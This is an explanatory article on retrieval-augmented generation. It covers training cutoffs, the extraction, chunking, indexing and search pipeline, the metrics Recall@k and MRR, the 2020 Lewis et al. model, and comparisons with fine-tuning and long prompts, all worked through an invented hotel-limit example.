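# Retrieval-augmented generation: how it gives language models missing information, and where the pipeline fails

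## What language models do not know, and how retrieval supplies it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Software first searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and copies them into the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. The model then uses these passages to write its answer. Patrick Lewis and colleagues named the method in 2020. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test collection that imitates a company's files, calls it the standard approach for giving models information that was not available during training.

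Language models need retrieval because of how they acquire facts. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model is good at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. This also encodes facts from the text in the weights. What a model knows from training alone is usually called parametric memory, and it is often enough. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of asking where the Louvre is, which the model can answer because the training text contained the answer. But a company can't add its own files to the weights the way it could add entries to a list, and once training ends, the weights don't change until the developer trains the model again.

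### What training leaves out

A language model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff, and the weights hold nothing later. Even a new model is therefore out of date on the day it is released. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a release date of 1 September 2026 and training data up to June. Anthropic's model table lists the same June cutoff for the successor, Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026.

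*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured how sharply a model's knowledge stops. It tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about the news of 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 2 against the correct one. Grok-4, from the company xAI, averaged about 1.7 on events up to late 2024. After that, its scores fell steeply and the share of questions it declined rose from 6.5 to 77 per cent, which at least spared users wrong answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, dropped from an average of 0.72 to 0.19 after September 2023, but it declined only 32 per cent of the later questions and answered the rest mostly wrongly. Newer models have later cutoffs, but their scores still drop after them.

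Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* that a model may confidently repeat an answer that has changed since the cutoff, so its confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer is current. Pęzik and colleagues found one such case, in which Llama 3.1 70B answered a question about lead in the blood of factory workers using older, less protective American thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had set a new limit in February 2024.

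Private documents should be missing from the training text whatever their date. In *ENTLORE*, Zheng, Wu and Liu (2026) built a test from 2,341 working documents of a real company, after replacing the names and shifting the dates. For 469 of the questions, a single document states the answer outright. Without any documents, eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered an average of 0.6 per cent of these questions correctly. When given the right documents, they averaged 87.4 per cent.

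The score was that close to zero partly because the names had been replaced with ones that no training text could contain. In *Wnuan*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) got a less extreme result with 707 questions from the formal documents of a heating company in Beijing. General-purpose models with no access to those documents gave acceptable answers to between 43 and 68 per cent of the questions, counting partly correct answers as acceptable. Many of the questions concern technical standards and general knowledge of the field, which a model can presumably often answer without the company's documents. But when asked for a spending limit that one company sets for one city, a model without those documents can only guess a plausible figure.

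Models can also fail to recall facts that appeared only rarely in their training text. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can produce that fact on request. In the storage test, the model received the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then completed the sentence or answered a question there. In the recall test, it answered questions about the fact without that text, in two phrasings and in both directions (which band first played at this club, and at which club did this band first play). Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited fifth, so storage was hardly the problem. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the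 popular ones but only 63.3 per cent of the rare ones. Letting the model reason before it answered improved recall most for the rare facts, but still left a gap of 12.5 points.

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) likewise ties factual recall to how often a topic appears in the training data, and also to model size. For a rare fact, a retrieved passage can help the model as the preceding text did in the Wikipedia experiment, and it can help more because it contains the answer.

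### Putting the missing text into the prompt

A model can use what its prompt contains without any change to its weights, and RAG rests on that. Take an invented company whose travel policy has a section headed "Hotel limits per night", with this table of amounts in euros:

| City | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo | 180 | 195 |
| Bergen | 165 | 170 |

The sentence "This limit rises by 10 per cent during trade fairs" appears below the table. An employee asks, "What can I spend per night on a hotel in Oslo in 2026?"

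The answer is 195 euros. No public text contains it, so a bigger or newer model would be no more likely to give it. With the policy section in the prompt, the model only has to read a small table. If the company later raises the limit and edits the policy, the system processes the new version, and the model can then answer correctly without further training. The employee can also check the answer against the passage shown beside it, which Jurafsky and Martin count among the method's main advantages.

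She could paste the policy into the prompt herself if she knew which document to open, but finding it is hard in a large company. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* models a firm with about 500,000 documents spread over nine systems, including chat, e-mail, support tickets and wikis, with misfiled documents, near-duplicates and contradictions added on purpose. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 tokens of input. A token is a word or a piece of one, so the limit allows fewer than two tokens per document, and only a selection of the documents can go into the prompt.

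### From the policy file to the answer

The pipeline has six steps. Extraction, splitting and indexing happen in advance, once for each document and again whenever it changes. Searching, building the prompt and generating the answer happen for every question.

Extraction converts a file, such as a PDF or a web page, into plain text. Good extraction software also keeps headings, table rows and columns, page numbers, and version dates. For the travel policy, the output should still show that 195 is in the Oslo row, under 2026.

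A splitter divides that text into chunks, which are the pieces of a document that the system indexes and retrieves as single units. The policy may be forty pages long, and the employee needs only one table from it, so a chunk has to be small enough to single out the table and large enough to make sense alone. As a starting point, *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) suggests chunks of 300 to 500 tokens that overlap their neighbours by 10 to 15 per cent and preserve headings and tables. Ideally, one chunk holds the heading "Hotel limits per night", the whole table and the sentence about trade fairs.

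Indexing turns the chunks into a searchable store called the index. One way to build it is to file each chunk under the words it contains, like the index at the back of a book, so that a search for "Oslo" finds the chunks containing that word. BM25 is the classic formula for ranking such matches. Another way is to have a separate model turn each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers made so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A search for "accommodation costs" can then find a chunk that mentions only hotels. Van Duijn and colleagues advise storing both, because exact words work well for names and numbers, while embeddings can match paraphrases.

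When the employee asks her question, the search compares it with the index and returns a list of chunks, best match first. Only the k highest-ranked chunks, called the top-k, go on to the next stage, and the system's designer chooses k. In the basic program that van Duijn and colleagues sketch, the search fetches 200 candidates, a slower model reorders them, and the best eight reach the prompt.

Building the prompt is a matter of a few lines of code, which join fixed instructions, the top-k chunks and the question into a single text. With k set to 2, the result might look like this:

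```
Answer the question from the excerpts below and name the excerpt
you used. If the excerpts do not contain the answer, say so.

Excerpt 1. Travel policy, section "Hotel limits per night"
Amounts in euros
City    | 2025 | 2026
Oslo    | 180  | 195
Bergen  | 165  | 170
This limit rises by 10 per cent during trade fairs.

Excerpt 2. Travel policy, section "Booking"
Employees book hotels through the travel desk.

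Question: What can I spend per night on a hotel in Oslo in 2026?
```

In the generation step, the model reads this text and gives the answer, 195 euros per night, from excerpt 1. It has to use the Oslo row, not the Bergen row, and the 2026 column, not the 2025 column. It also has to leave out the 10 per cent increase for trade fairs, which would raise the limit to 214.50 euros, because the question doesn't mention one. The evidence, meaning the passage or table cell that supports a correct answer, is the cell containing 195 and its row and column headings. Excerpt 2 is also about hotels, and a search could easily rank it high, but it doesn't contain the answer.

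### Measuring the search

Improving such a system requires knowing how often the search finds the evidence, separately from how well the model uses it. The simplest measure of the search is Recall@k, the share of questions for which the chunk with the evidence is among the top k results. Suppose there are three test questions, and this chunk ranks first for one, second for another, and fourth for the third. Recall@1 is then 33 per cent, Recall@2 is 67 per cent, and Recall@4 is 100 per cent.

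Some questions need more than one piece of evidence. For these, researchers often calculate Recall@k as the share of the needed pieces that appear in the top k chunks. If the employee asks for her hotel limit and her meal allowance, which are in different chunks, and the top k include only one of them, Recall@k for that question is 50 per cent.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives credit for a high position. For each question it takes one divided by the rank of the first correct result, and then it averages over the questions. The three test questions give

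MRR = (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58.

A question adds zero if the search never finds its evidence. The two measures can give different results, so it matters which one a designer uses. Suppose the prompt has room for eight chunks. Moving the evidence from fourth place to first raises that question's score from 0.25 to 1 but may not change the answer, because the chunk was already in the prompt. Moving it from ninth place to eighth raises the score by just over 0.01 but adds the evidence to the prompt for the first time.

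### How an answer gets lost on the way

Each step works on the previous step's output, and any of them can lose the 195. Extraction can flatten the table into "Oslo 180 195 Bergen 165 170", which drops the years. Splitting can put the column headings in one chunk and the Oslo row in the next, or cut off the sentence about trade fairs, so that "this limit" no longer refers to anything. A stale index may still hold last year's policy, which had no 2026 column. The search can rank the right chunk ninth when k is eight. The code that builds the prompt can trim a long chunk just above the Oslo row. Even with the whole table in its prompt, the model can still answer 180.

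Small losses at each of the six steps add up. If each step kept the answer intact for 95 per cent of questions, and the failures were independent, the system would answer about 74 per cent of them correctly.

Even strong models are unreliable at the last step. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) tests models on workplace records that change over time. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 68 per cent overall with 50 retrieved records in its prompt. With ten records, it correctly answered 67.5 per cent of questions asking for a plainly stated fact, but only 32.5 per cent of those where records from different times conflict. Part of that shortfall may come from records the search missed. The Oslo question also requires choosing between an old figure and a current one, but the travel policy makes this easy by printing the year above each figure.

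Later steps can do little to repair the damage. A capable model may guess, perhaps correctly, that the second of two unlabelled figures belongs to the later year. A reranker, the slower model that reorders the candidates, can move a chunk from 150th place to first, but only if the search returned that chunk. Searching again with different wording can find a chunk that the first search missed, but it cannot recover a column heading that was lost during extraction.

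The ENTLORE test shows how much a model's score depends on the search. On questions with a plainly stated answer, the same eight models averaged 62.4 per cent with keyword search and 46.1 per cent with dense retrieval, which ranks chunks by their embeddings. Keyword search may not do better on other collections, since the company's original documents were in Chinese and keyword scores were sensitive to the translation and renaming. Across the whole test, 71 per cent of the difference came from questions for which only keyword search had found every document needed. Where both searches had found them all, the models scored almost the same, 75.7 per cent with keyword search and 72.1 per cent with dense retrieval. Zheng and colleagues also let the models search the embedding index again, for up to 30 rounds per question, which raised the average on the plainly stated facts from 46.1 to 48.5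 per cent.

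## The 2020 model that named the method, and the alternatives to it

The system that gave RAG its name was more complex than the prompt for the Oslo question. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) trained the search and the language model together and merged the results with probability formulas that few systems use today. One of their experiments is still useful because it shows directly what a searchable store of text adds to a trained model.

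### How the 2020 model worked

The store was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, which Lewis and colleagues cut into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. The retriever, the part that searches, consisted of two versions of BERT, a small language model that turns text into embeddings. One version embedded all the chunks in advance, and the other embedded each question as it arrived. To compare a question with a chunk, the system multiplied the two lists number by number and added up the products. It then turned these scores into probabilities:

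```
p_η(z | x)  ∝  exp( d(z) · q(x) )
```

Here x is the question, z is a chunk, q(x) and d(z) are their embeddings, and η stands for the retriever's weights. The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the system still has to scale the values so they add up to one. Because of the exponential, a chunk that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times the probability.

The generator, the part that writes, was BART, a model with 400 million weights. It read the question joined to a single chunk and predicted the answer token by token. It did this separately for each of the top-ranked chunks, usually five or ten, so the system had several predictions and needed a way to merge them. Lewis and colleagues tried two:

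```
RAG-Sequence:   p(y | x)  ≈  Σ_z  p_η(z | x) · Π_i  p_θ(y_i | x, z, y_<i)

RAG-Token:      p(y | x)  ≈  Π_i  Σ_z  p_η(z | x) · p_θ(y_i | x, z, y_<i)
```

The left side, p(y | x), is the probability that the system gives answer y to question x. The answer's i-th token is y_i, and y_<i is all the tokens before it. The generator, BART, has weights θ, and p_θ(y_i | x, z, y_<i) is the probability that it writes y_i next, given the question, one chunk z and the answer so far. Σ_z sums over the top-k chunks, and Π_i multiplies over the tokens of the answer. Both formulas are approximations because they leave out the millions of chunks below the top k.

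The only difference is the order of adding and multiplying, but it matters. Suppose the employee asks for the 2026 hotel limits in Oslo and Bergen, and the policy describes each city in a chunk of its own. The retriever gives both chunks a probability of 0.5. Counting each amount as one token, the correct answer is "195" followed by "170". With the Oslo chunk, the generator gives 195 a probability of 0.9 as the first token, but it gives 170 only 0.1 as the second, because this chunk doesn't mention Bergen. With the Bergen chunk, the two probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The correct answer then gets these probabilities:

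```
RAG-Sequence:   0.5 × (0.9 × 0.1)  +  0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9)              =  0.09

RAG-Token:      (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) × (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9)    =  0.25
```

RAG-Sequence scores the whole answer against each chunk separately, and neither chunk supports all of it. RAG-Token averages over the chunks at every token, so it can take the first amount from one chunk and the second from the other.

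The same freedom does harm when the chunks contradict each other. Suppose they are the 2025 and 2026 versions of the Oslo limit, and the answer consists of an amount and a year. With the same probabilities as before, RAG-Token gives the false answer "195, 2025" a probability of 0.25, exactly as much as the true answer "195, 2026". RAG-Sequence gives the false answer 0.09 and the true one 0.41. (The example ignores that a real generator takes the amount it has just written into account when it chooses the year.)

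Lewis and colleagues observed this kind of mixing when RAG-Token wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. One retrieved chunk mentioned *A Farewell to Arms* and another *The Sun Also Rises*, and each chunk had the most influence at the point where its title began. After the first word or so of a title, the influence evened out. BART could finish the titles without the chunks, and did so when Lewis and colleagues gave it only the opening words.

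### Training without knowing the right document

Training the system required only questions and their correct answers. The data didn't record which chunk the system should retrieve, so Lewis and colleagues treated the chunk as a hidden variable, which affects the outcome but isn't observed. Their formulas include every candidate in the top k, weighted by its probability.

Training then adjusted the weights to maximize p(y | x) for the correct answers. If one chunk made the correct answer more likely than the other chunks did, giving that chunk more probability raised the total, so the retriever learned to move the question's embedding closer to that chunk's. The chunk embeddings stayed fixed, because changing the model that produced them would have meant embedding all 21 million chunks again.

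In an earlier project, some of the same researchers had trained the retriever to find passages that contain the answers to questions, using questions from two of the tests in the paper. Joint training still improved the results. On development questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, RAG-Sequence scored 41.2 per cent with the retriever frozen and 44.0 per cent with joint training. When BM25 replaced the retriever, the score was 31.8 per cent. BM25 was slightly better only on FEVER, a fact-checking test in which most claims contain names that a word search can match.

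### What it achieved

RAG-Sequence answered 44.5 per cent of the Natural Questions test set in exactly the expected words. The best closed-book model, which answers from its weights alone, reached 36.6 per cent. It was a version of T5 with 11 billion weights, about 27 times as many as BART. For this kind of question, a small model with search could beat a much larger one without it. Human judges compared 452 pairs of quiz clues and found RAG's clue more factual in 42.7 per cent of pairs and the clue from BART alone more factual in 7.1 per cent.

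When none of the retrieved chunks contained the answer, the model still answered 11.8 per cent of questions correctly. A system that only copies phrases from passages would have scored zero. Some of the correct answers probably came from indirect clues in the chunks and others from BART's weights. This helps in a quiz, but it means that a correct answer from a RAG system doesn't prove that the system found the evidence. That may be a problem for an employer who wants every answer to come from the current travel policy.

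To show where the model's answers came from, Lewis and colleagues built a second index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia. They listed 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between then and December 2018, then asked the same model who held each one, once with each index.

| Index | Correct for the 2016 office-holders | Correct for the 2018 office-holders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
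| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The two runs used the same weights and questions and differed only in the index, so the change in the answers must have come from the index. An ordinary test score can't establish this. In their review *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may have known an answer already and that a citation may merely add a source to it. They argue that crediting retrieval with a correct answer requires showing that the model would have failed without the evidence and that the evidence changed what it wrote. The swap test comes close to showing both. It also shows the practical benefit, since replacing the text updated the model's answers by two years without any training.

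Even with the matching index, about three answers in ten were wrong. The 12 per cent in the lower row may come from newer articles that still name the previous office-holder. That would be an early case of old and new facts conflicting in the same index.

### What changed after 2020

Current systems keep the index and the search but mostly drop the formulas. According to Tang and colleagues, the default is now to leave the language model unchanged and combine the retrieved passages and the question into one prompt. This works with any model that accepts a long enough prompt, including commercial models whose weights are secret. Developers usually train the retriever separately or use one that someone else has trained.

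With all the chunks in one prompt, no averaging is necessary. The model can take the Oslo limit from one chunk and the Bergen limit from another, and it can detect when two chunks give different years. But the retriever's probabilities no longer weight the answer. Unless the designer adds a label, a doubtful match enters the prompt in the same way as a certain one. The retriever also stops learning from wrong answers, so someone has to measure and fix its errors.

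The 2020 model searched exactly once for every question. Many models can now call a search tool and decide whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, which Tang and colleagues call agentic RAG. In the systems they examined, the model still uses a prebuilt index, which it doesn't change.

### The first alternative: training on the new facts

Instead of retrieving the travel policy, the company could fine-tune a model on it, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of texts. If fine-tuning worked well for facts, the model could give the hotel limits without an index or a search.

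How well fine-tuning works depends heavily on the form of the training text. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, tested three open models with about 7 billion weights each on Wikipedia's accounts of 2024 events, which were too recent for the models to know. The questions had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The unchanged models averaged 29 per cent. Training on the raw articles raised this only to 35 per cent, while RAG raised it to 69 per cent. The highest score, 84 per cent, came from fine-tuning on questions with their correct answers.

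The test behind that last result favoured fine-tuning over retrieval. Yang and colleagues had two language models write questions about every passage, then used one model's questions for training and the other's for the test, so the fine-tuned models had practised on questions about the same passages. They had also practised choosing among four options, which the models with RAG had seen only in three examples in the prompt. The weak result for raw text may be too pessimistic, because the training adjusted only a small set of added weights. Still, the gap between 35 and 84 per cent suggests that a company has to turn its files into questions and answers before training a model on them, and cover every fact that an employee might ask about.

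Fine-tuning can also damage a model's existing abilities. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, trained SmolLM3-3B on 9,600 questions and answers from recent biomedical articles. Its accuracy on the new questions rose by 21 points, but its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 71 to 9 per cent. The main cause seems to be that the model learned to give short answers. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and across three models and two subjects, the typical reply to an IFEval prompt shrank from 190 words to 20. When asked for a lowercase letter urging a friend to vote, SmolLM3 wrote a single sentence that began with a capital. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed, so the models had probably kept their knowledge but stopped writing full answers.

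Shi, Kou and Zhou found a remedy for much of this. Before training, they had the original model answer 9,600 general instructions, and during training they kept the new model close to those answers. The average loss on five general tests fell from 28.1 points to 2.4. The models still learned few new facts. With or without the remedy, they gained only about 15 points on questions that asked about the taught facts in new words.

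Other papers report similar trade-offs. *DKL* (2026) notes that further training on raw text weakens a model's ability to follow instructions, and proposes training an earlier version of the model and merging the two sets of weights. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained with the method that best preserved old abilities learned almost nothing from recent news, and answered less than 11 per cent of new questions correctly. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) trains models on statutes they had got wrong, and finds that correcting some facts can make the models lose others they had right.

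Fine-tuning can be the better choice when the owner has access to the weights, the facts rarely change, and there are enough good questions and answers to cover them. It also teaches a model a skill or a style more reliably than a retrieved passage does. It is a poor fit for the hotel limits because they change every year. The company can update an index by replacing one chunk, but with fine-tuning it has to train the model again, check that 195 has replaced 180, and make sure that nothing else has broken. A fine-tuned model also leaves the company without a passage to show beside the answer.

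A company can also combine the two, and retrieval helps even with text that a model has already seen in training. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch, with 30 million to 3 billion weights, and varied how much text went into training and how much into an index. For the larger models, an index of text from the training data gave 72 to 92 per cent of the benefit of an index of new text. This fits the earlier finding by Calderon and colleagues that models often fail to recall facts they have stored.

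### The second alternative: putting everything into the prompt

The other way to avoid searching is to put all the documents in the prompt and let the model find the relevant passage, which removes the risk that a search will miss it. This was not feasible in 2020, but a forty-page travel policy now takes up only a few per cent of the largest prompts that models accept.

Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, compared the two approaches on 162 questions about three factory machines. They gave two inexpensive models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, either the retrieved passages or the complete manuals for all three machines.

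| | RAG with embeddings | All manuals in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65.4% | 73.1% |
| Input tokens per question | 8,399 | 247,754 |
| Cost per question | $0.0045 | $0.1181 |
| Average time to answer | 5.4 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

The complete manuals gave more correct answers than RAG, at 26 times the cost. The difference in time was not statistically significant. In 52 cases only the long prompt led to a correct answer, and in 27 cases only RAG did. A thousand questions would cost about $118 with the complete manuals, compared with $4.50 with RAG. Hamilton and colleagues counted every token at full price, so a discount for sending the same manuals repeatedly would narrow the cost gap.

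Results on novels are similar. *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,124 questions about 103 complete books. When the book fitted into the prompt, reading all of it beat simple RAG by 10.9 per cent on average, and beat a version that let the model search up to eight times by 4.4 per cent. Simple RAG retrieved only three chunks of 512 tokens, from books that often ran to more than 250,000 tokens. The long prompt's advantage disappeared when Du and colleagues counted books that were too long for a model as failures. Tang and colleagues likewise found that long prompts led by an average of between 3.6 and 13.1 per cent, at a much higher price, on tests whose evidence fits into the prompt.

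Much of RAG's disadvantage comes from questions that need several pieces of evidence. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, found that a search finds at least one relevant chunk far more reliably than it finds all the chunks a question requires. The search looks for text that resembles the question, but the second fact may only seem relevant to someone who knows the first. They also found that splitting documents into chunks removes details some questions rely on, such as the document's title or author. Their comparison with long prompts is only a rough guide, since it used 50 questions per test for the commercial models. On the news articles, the long prompt also always included the right articles along with 20 others, while RAG had to search all 609.

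### Long prompts have a cost in accuracy too

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (October 2025) tested whether extra text hurts a model's performance even when the model can find the passage it needs. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and inserted thousands of irrelevant tokens between the facts and the question. To check that a model could still find the facts, they separately asked it to repeat them word for word.

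Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, could repeat 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly in prompts of 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2 per cent. Across the models and tasks tested, accuracy fell by between 13.9 and 85 per cent, at prompt lengths well within what the developers advertise.

The essays used as filler in this experiment might have distracted the models, so Du, Tian and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In one example, the problem states that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 plus 46. With 25,000 spaces after these facts, a model repeated all of them correctly and worked out that x2 was 100, but then answered that x3 couldn't be determined. When the researchers moved the facts to the end of the prompt, next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20 per cent for Llama and 17 per cent for Mistral 7B, the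 other open model. Finally, they blocked the two models from processing the filler, so that it only added distance between the facts and the question. With 30,000 blocked tokens, both models still lost at least 7.9 points on every task.

Current systems may not show losses this large. Llama and Mistral were small models from 2024, and the commercial models in the study lost less. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points depending on the task, and Gemini 2.0 improved in arithmetic. Still, the experiment shows that finding a fact and using it are separate abilities, and that a long prompt can make a model worse at using a fact without making it worse at finding it.

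Du, Tian and colleagues propose a remedy in which the model copies out the relevant facts and then answers from this copy in a new, short prompt. This raised Mistral's score from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent on arithmetic problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler. In effect, the model does its own retrieval, and the short prompt looks much like the one a RAG system builds.

Long prompts beat RAG in one set of studies and reduce accuracy in another because the studies compare them with different things. Du, Tian and colleagues compare a long prompt with a short one that always contains the evidence, whereas a real search sometimes misses it. The better choice depends on whether more accuracy is lost to the long prompt or to missed evidence. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly from a short prompt with the evidence and 80 per cent from a very long one. Ignoring lucky guesses,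 RAG is more accurate if the search finds the complete evidence for more than 80/90, or about 89 per cent, of the questions. A search that finds any given piece of evidence 95 per cent of the time would be good enough for questions that need one piece. For questions that need three, it would find all of them only 86 per cent of the time, if the misses are independent, and the long prompt would be more accurate.

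Long prompts therefore work best with a small set of documents, questions that draw on many parts of them, and few enough users that the cost doesn't matter much. RAG suits large collections and frequent questions whose answers sit in one or two places. The half-million documents in EnterpriseRAG-Bench don't fit in a prompt, so they require RAG.

Many cases fall in between, and Hamilton and colleagues suggest mixing the methods. A system could use RAG by default and switch to the complete manuals when the search looks uncertain or a question needs several passages. It could also identify the right machine first and load only the matching sections of its manual. For the hotel question, the search would only have to find the travel policy among the company's files. The model could then read all forty pages, so the table, its headings and the sentence about trade fairs would stay together.

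## Extracting text from documents and splitting it into chunks

Extraction and splitting happen before anyone asks a question, so a mistake in either step goes into the index and affects the answer to every later question about that passage.

### Getting the text out of the file

A PDF file records where each character appears on the page, but often not which characters belong to the same paragraph or table row, or in what order a person would read them. Extraction software has to work this out. If it takes the characters in the order in which the file stores them, it can mix lines from the left and right columns of a two-column page, or put a footer in the middle of a sentence. In the travel policy, such a mistake could move the sentence about trade fairs from the hotel limits to a paragraph on meals.

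A scanned page contains only a picture of its text. A simple extraction program returns nothing for it, often without an error message, so the page is left out of the index. Optical character recognition (OCR) software can read the picture, but it makes mistakes, and wrong digits are harder to notice than wrong letters. A reader can easily tell that "Osl0" means Oslo, but a limit of "196" that should be "195" still looks plausible.

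Headings are also hard to extract, because in many PDFs they are just larger or bolder text. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (Chong, 2026) describes a program that first looks for the bookmarks some PDFs contain. If there are none, it infers the headings from the size, weight and spacing of the text, and as a last resort it uses first lines. It found headings in all eight test documents, which included personnel rules and travel policies, but all eight already had recognisable headings.

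Leftovers from the page layout can also get into the index. Kreileder, Reisinger and Fischer (2026), in *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts*, built a small system on 13 university theses. Half of their ten questions were about general details such as the title, the author and the supervisors. For these, the median retrieval score was zero with all three splitting methods, compared with up to about 0.5 for questions about a thesis's content. They point to text from the opening pages that the cleaning had not removed, including the rows of dots in tables of contents. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, since a small language model judged the results and only a few passages counted as correct for the general questions.

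### Where to cut

The simplest splitter cuts after a fixed number of tokens, wherever that falls. Designers usually let neighbouring windows overlap, so that text near a cut appears in both. If each window has W tokens and shares O of them with the window before it, the positions are:

```
chunk i  =  tokens  (i − 1)·(W − O) + 1   to   (i − 1)·(W − O) + W
```

With windows of 512 tokens and an overlap of 50, the first chunk runs from token 1 to token 512 and the second from token 463 to token 974.

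Without overlap, a cut could fall just below the table of hotel limits:

```
Chunk 17
Hotel limits per night. Amounts in euros
City    | 2025 | 2026
Oslo    | 180  | 195
Bergen  | 165  | 170

Chunk 18
This limit rises by 10 per cent during trade fairs.
Booking. Employees book hotels through the travel desk.
```

Suppose the employee now asks what she can spend per night in Oslo during a trade fair in 2026. The correct answer, 214.50 euros, requires both chunks. If the search returns only chunk 18, the prompt will contain the increase but not the amount it applies to. If it returns only chunk 17, the model will probably answer 195, and the table shown beside the answer will seem to confirm it. Even if the search returns both, it may rank a chunk about meal allowances between them, and "this limit" could then seem to mean the limit on meals.

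A 50-token overlap would probably repeat this small table at the top of chunk 18. If the table had thirty cities, the overlap would repeat only the last few rows, without the column headings.

Recursive splitting first divides the text at the blank lines between paragraphs. If a piece is still too long, it divides that piece at line breaks, then, if necessary, between sentences, and finally between words. It usually combines short neighbouring pieces until the chunk is full. The cuts seldom fall in the middle of a sentence, but they can still separate a table from the sentence below it.

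Other splitters group a set number of sentences or paragraphs. If each chunk holds two paragraphs and overlaps the next by one, any two neighbouring paragraphs share a chunk. The table and the sentence about trade fairs would therefore stay together wherever they stood in the document, but nearly every paragraph would be indexed twice.

Semantic splitting tries to divide text where the topic changes. The program embeds each sentence, compares it with the next and starts a new chunk where the similarity drops sharply. This works better for running prose than for a policy with tables. A row of amounts may get a very different embedding from the sentence that explains it, so the program could put them in separate chunks.

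A language model can also choose where to split the text. In one such method, LumberChunker, a model marks where the topic shifts between paragraphs. In proposition splitting, the model rewrites the text as separate factual statements, such as "The hotel limit in Oslo in 2026 is 195 euros per night". Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, found that propositions did worst of six methods at finding the right document in a collection, although a statement like the one above seems ideal for the employee's first question. Their ranking scores were between 15 and 27 per cent below those of paragraph chunks, probably because such short statements lose the topic of the document around them. Splitting with a model is also slow. LumberChunker processed about one document per second, compared with 1,854 for splitting at paragraphs.

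Heading-aware splitting follows the document's own structure, keeping each section together where possible. It often puts the document's title and the section heading at the top of every chunk, so if a section called "Hotel limits per night" is too long for one chunk, the later pieces still carry that heading. It can also produce far fewer chunks. In *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026), splitting by structure gave 911 chunks, compared with 4,014 for fixed windows and 10,685 for semantic splitting, and the average search took 431 milliseconds instead of 510 and 846. But fewer chunks means longer ones, so the same number of search results takes up more of the prompt.

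### How long a chunk should be

A very short chunk is easy to match if it contains the right words, but it may not make sense alone. "This limit rises by 10 per cent during trade fairs" doesn't contain the word "hotel", so a search for hotel costs may miss it. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (Cirillo, Desiato et al., 2026) tested six embedding models on short Italian passages split into chunks of 8 to 128 words. Retrieval was markedly worse below 16 words and stopped improving at 32, by which point most chunks held nearly a whole passage. On longer documents, the scores would probably level off at a larger chunk size.

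When a chunk is long, a single relevant sentence has little effect on its embedding. Many embedding models compute one vector (a list of numbers) per token and average them to get the embedding of the chunk. The sentence about trade fairs has about a dozen tokens, so it contributes about a fifth of the average in a 60-token chunk but only about a fiftieth in a 600-token chunk, where the embedding mostly reflects the surrounding policy text. Long chunks also make the prompt longer. Eight 500-token chunks take up 4,000 tokens and eight 2,000-token chunks take up 16,000, and the extra text can lower a model's accuracy even when the prompt contains the evidence.

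One way round this is to search small chunks but give the model larger ones. Each small chunk, called the child, points to the larger section it came from, called the parent. The system compares the question with children of perhaps 100 tokens, then puts the parents of the best matches into the prompt. A child containing only the sentence about trade fairs would closely match a question about trade fairs, and the parent added to the prompt would include the table.

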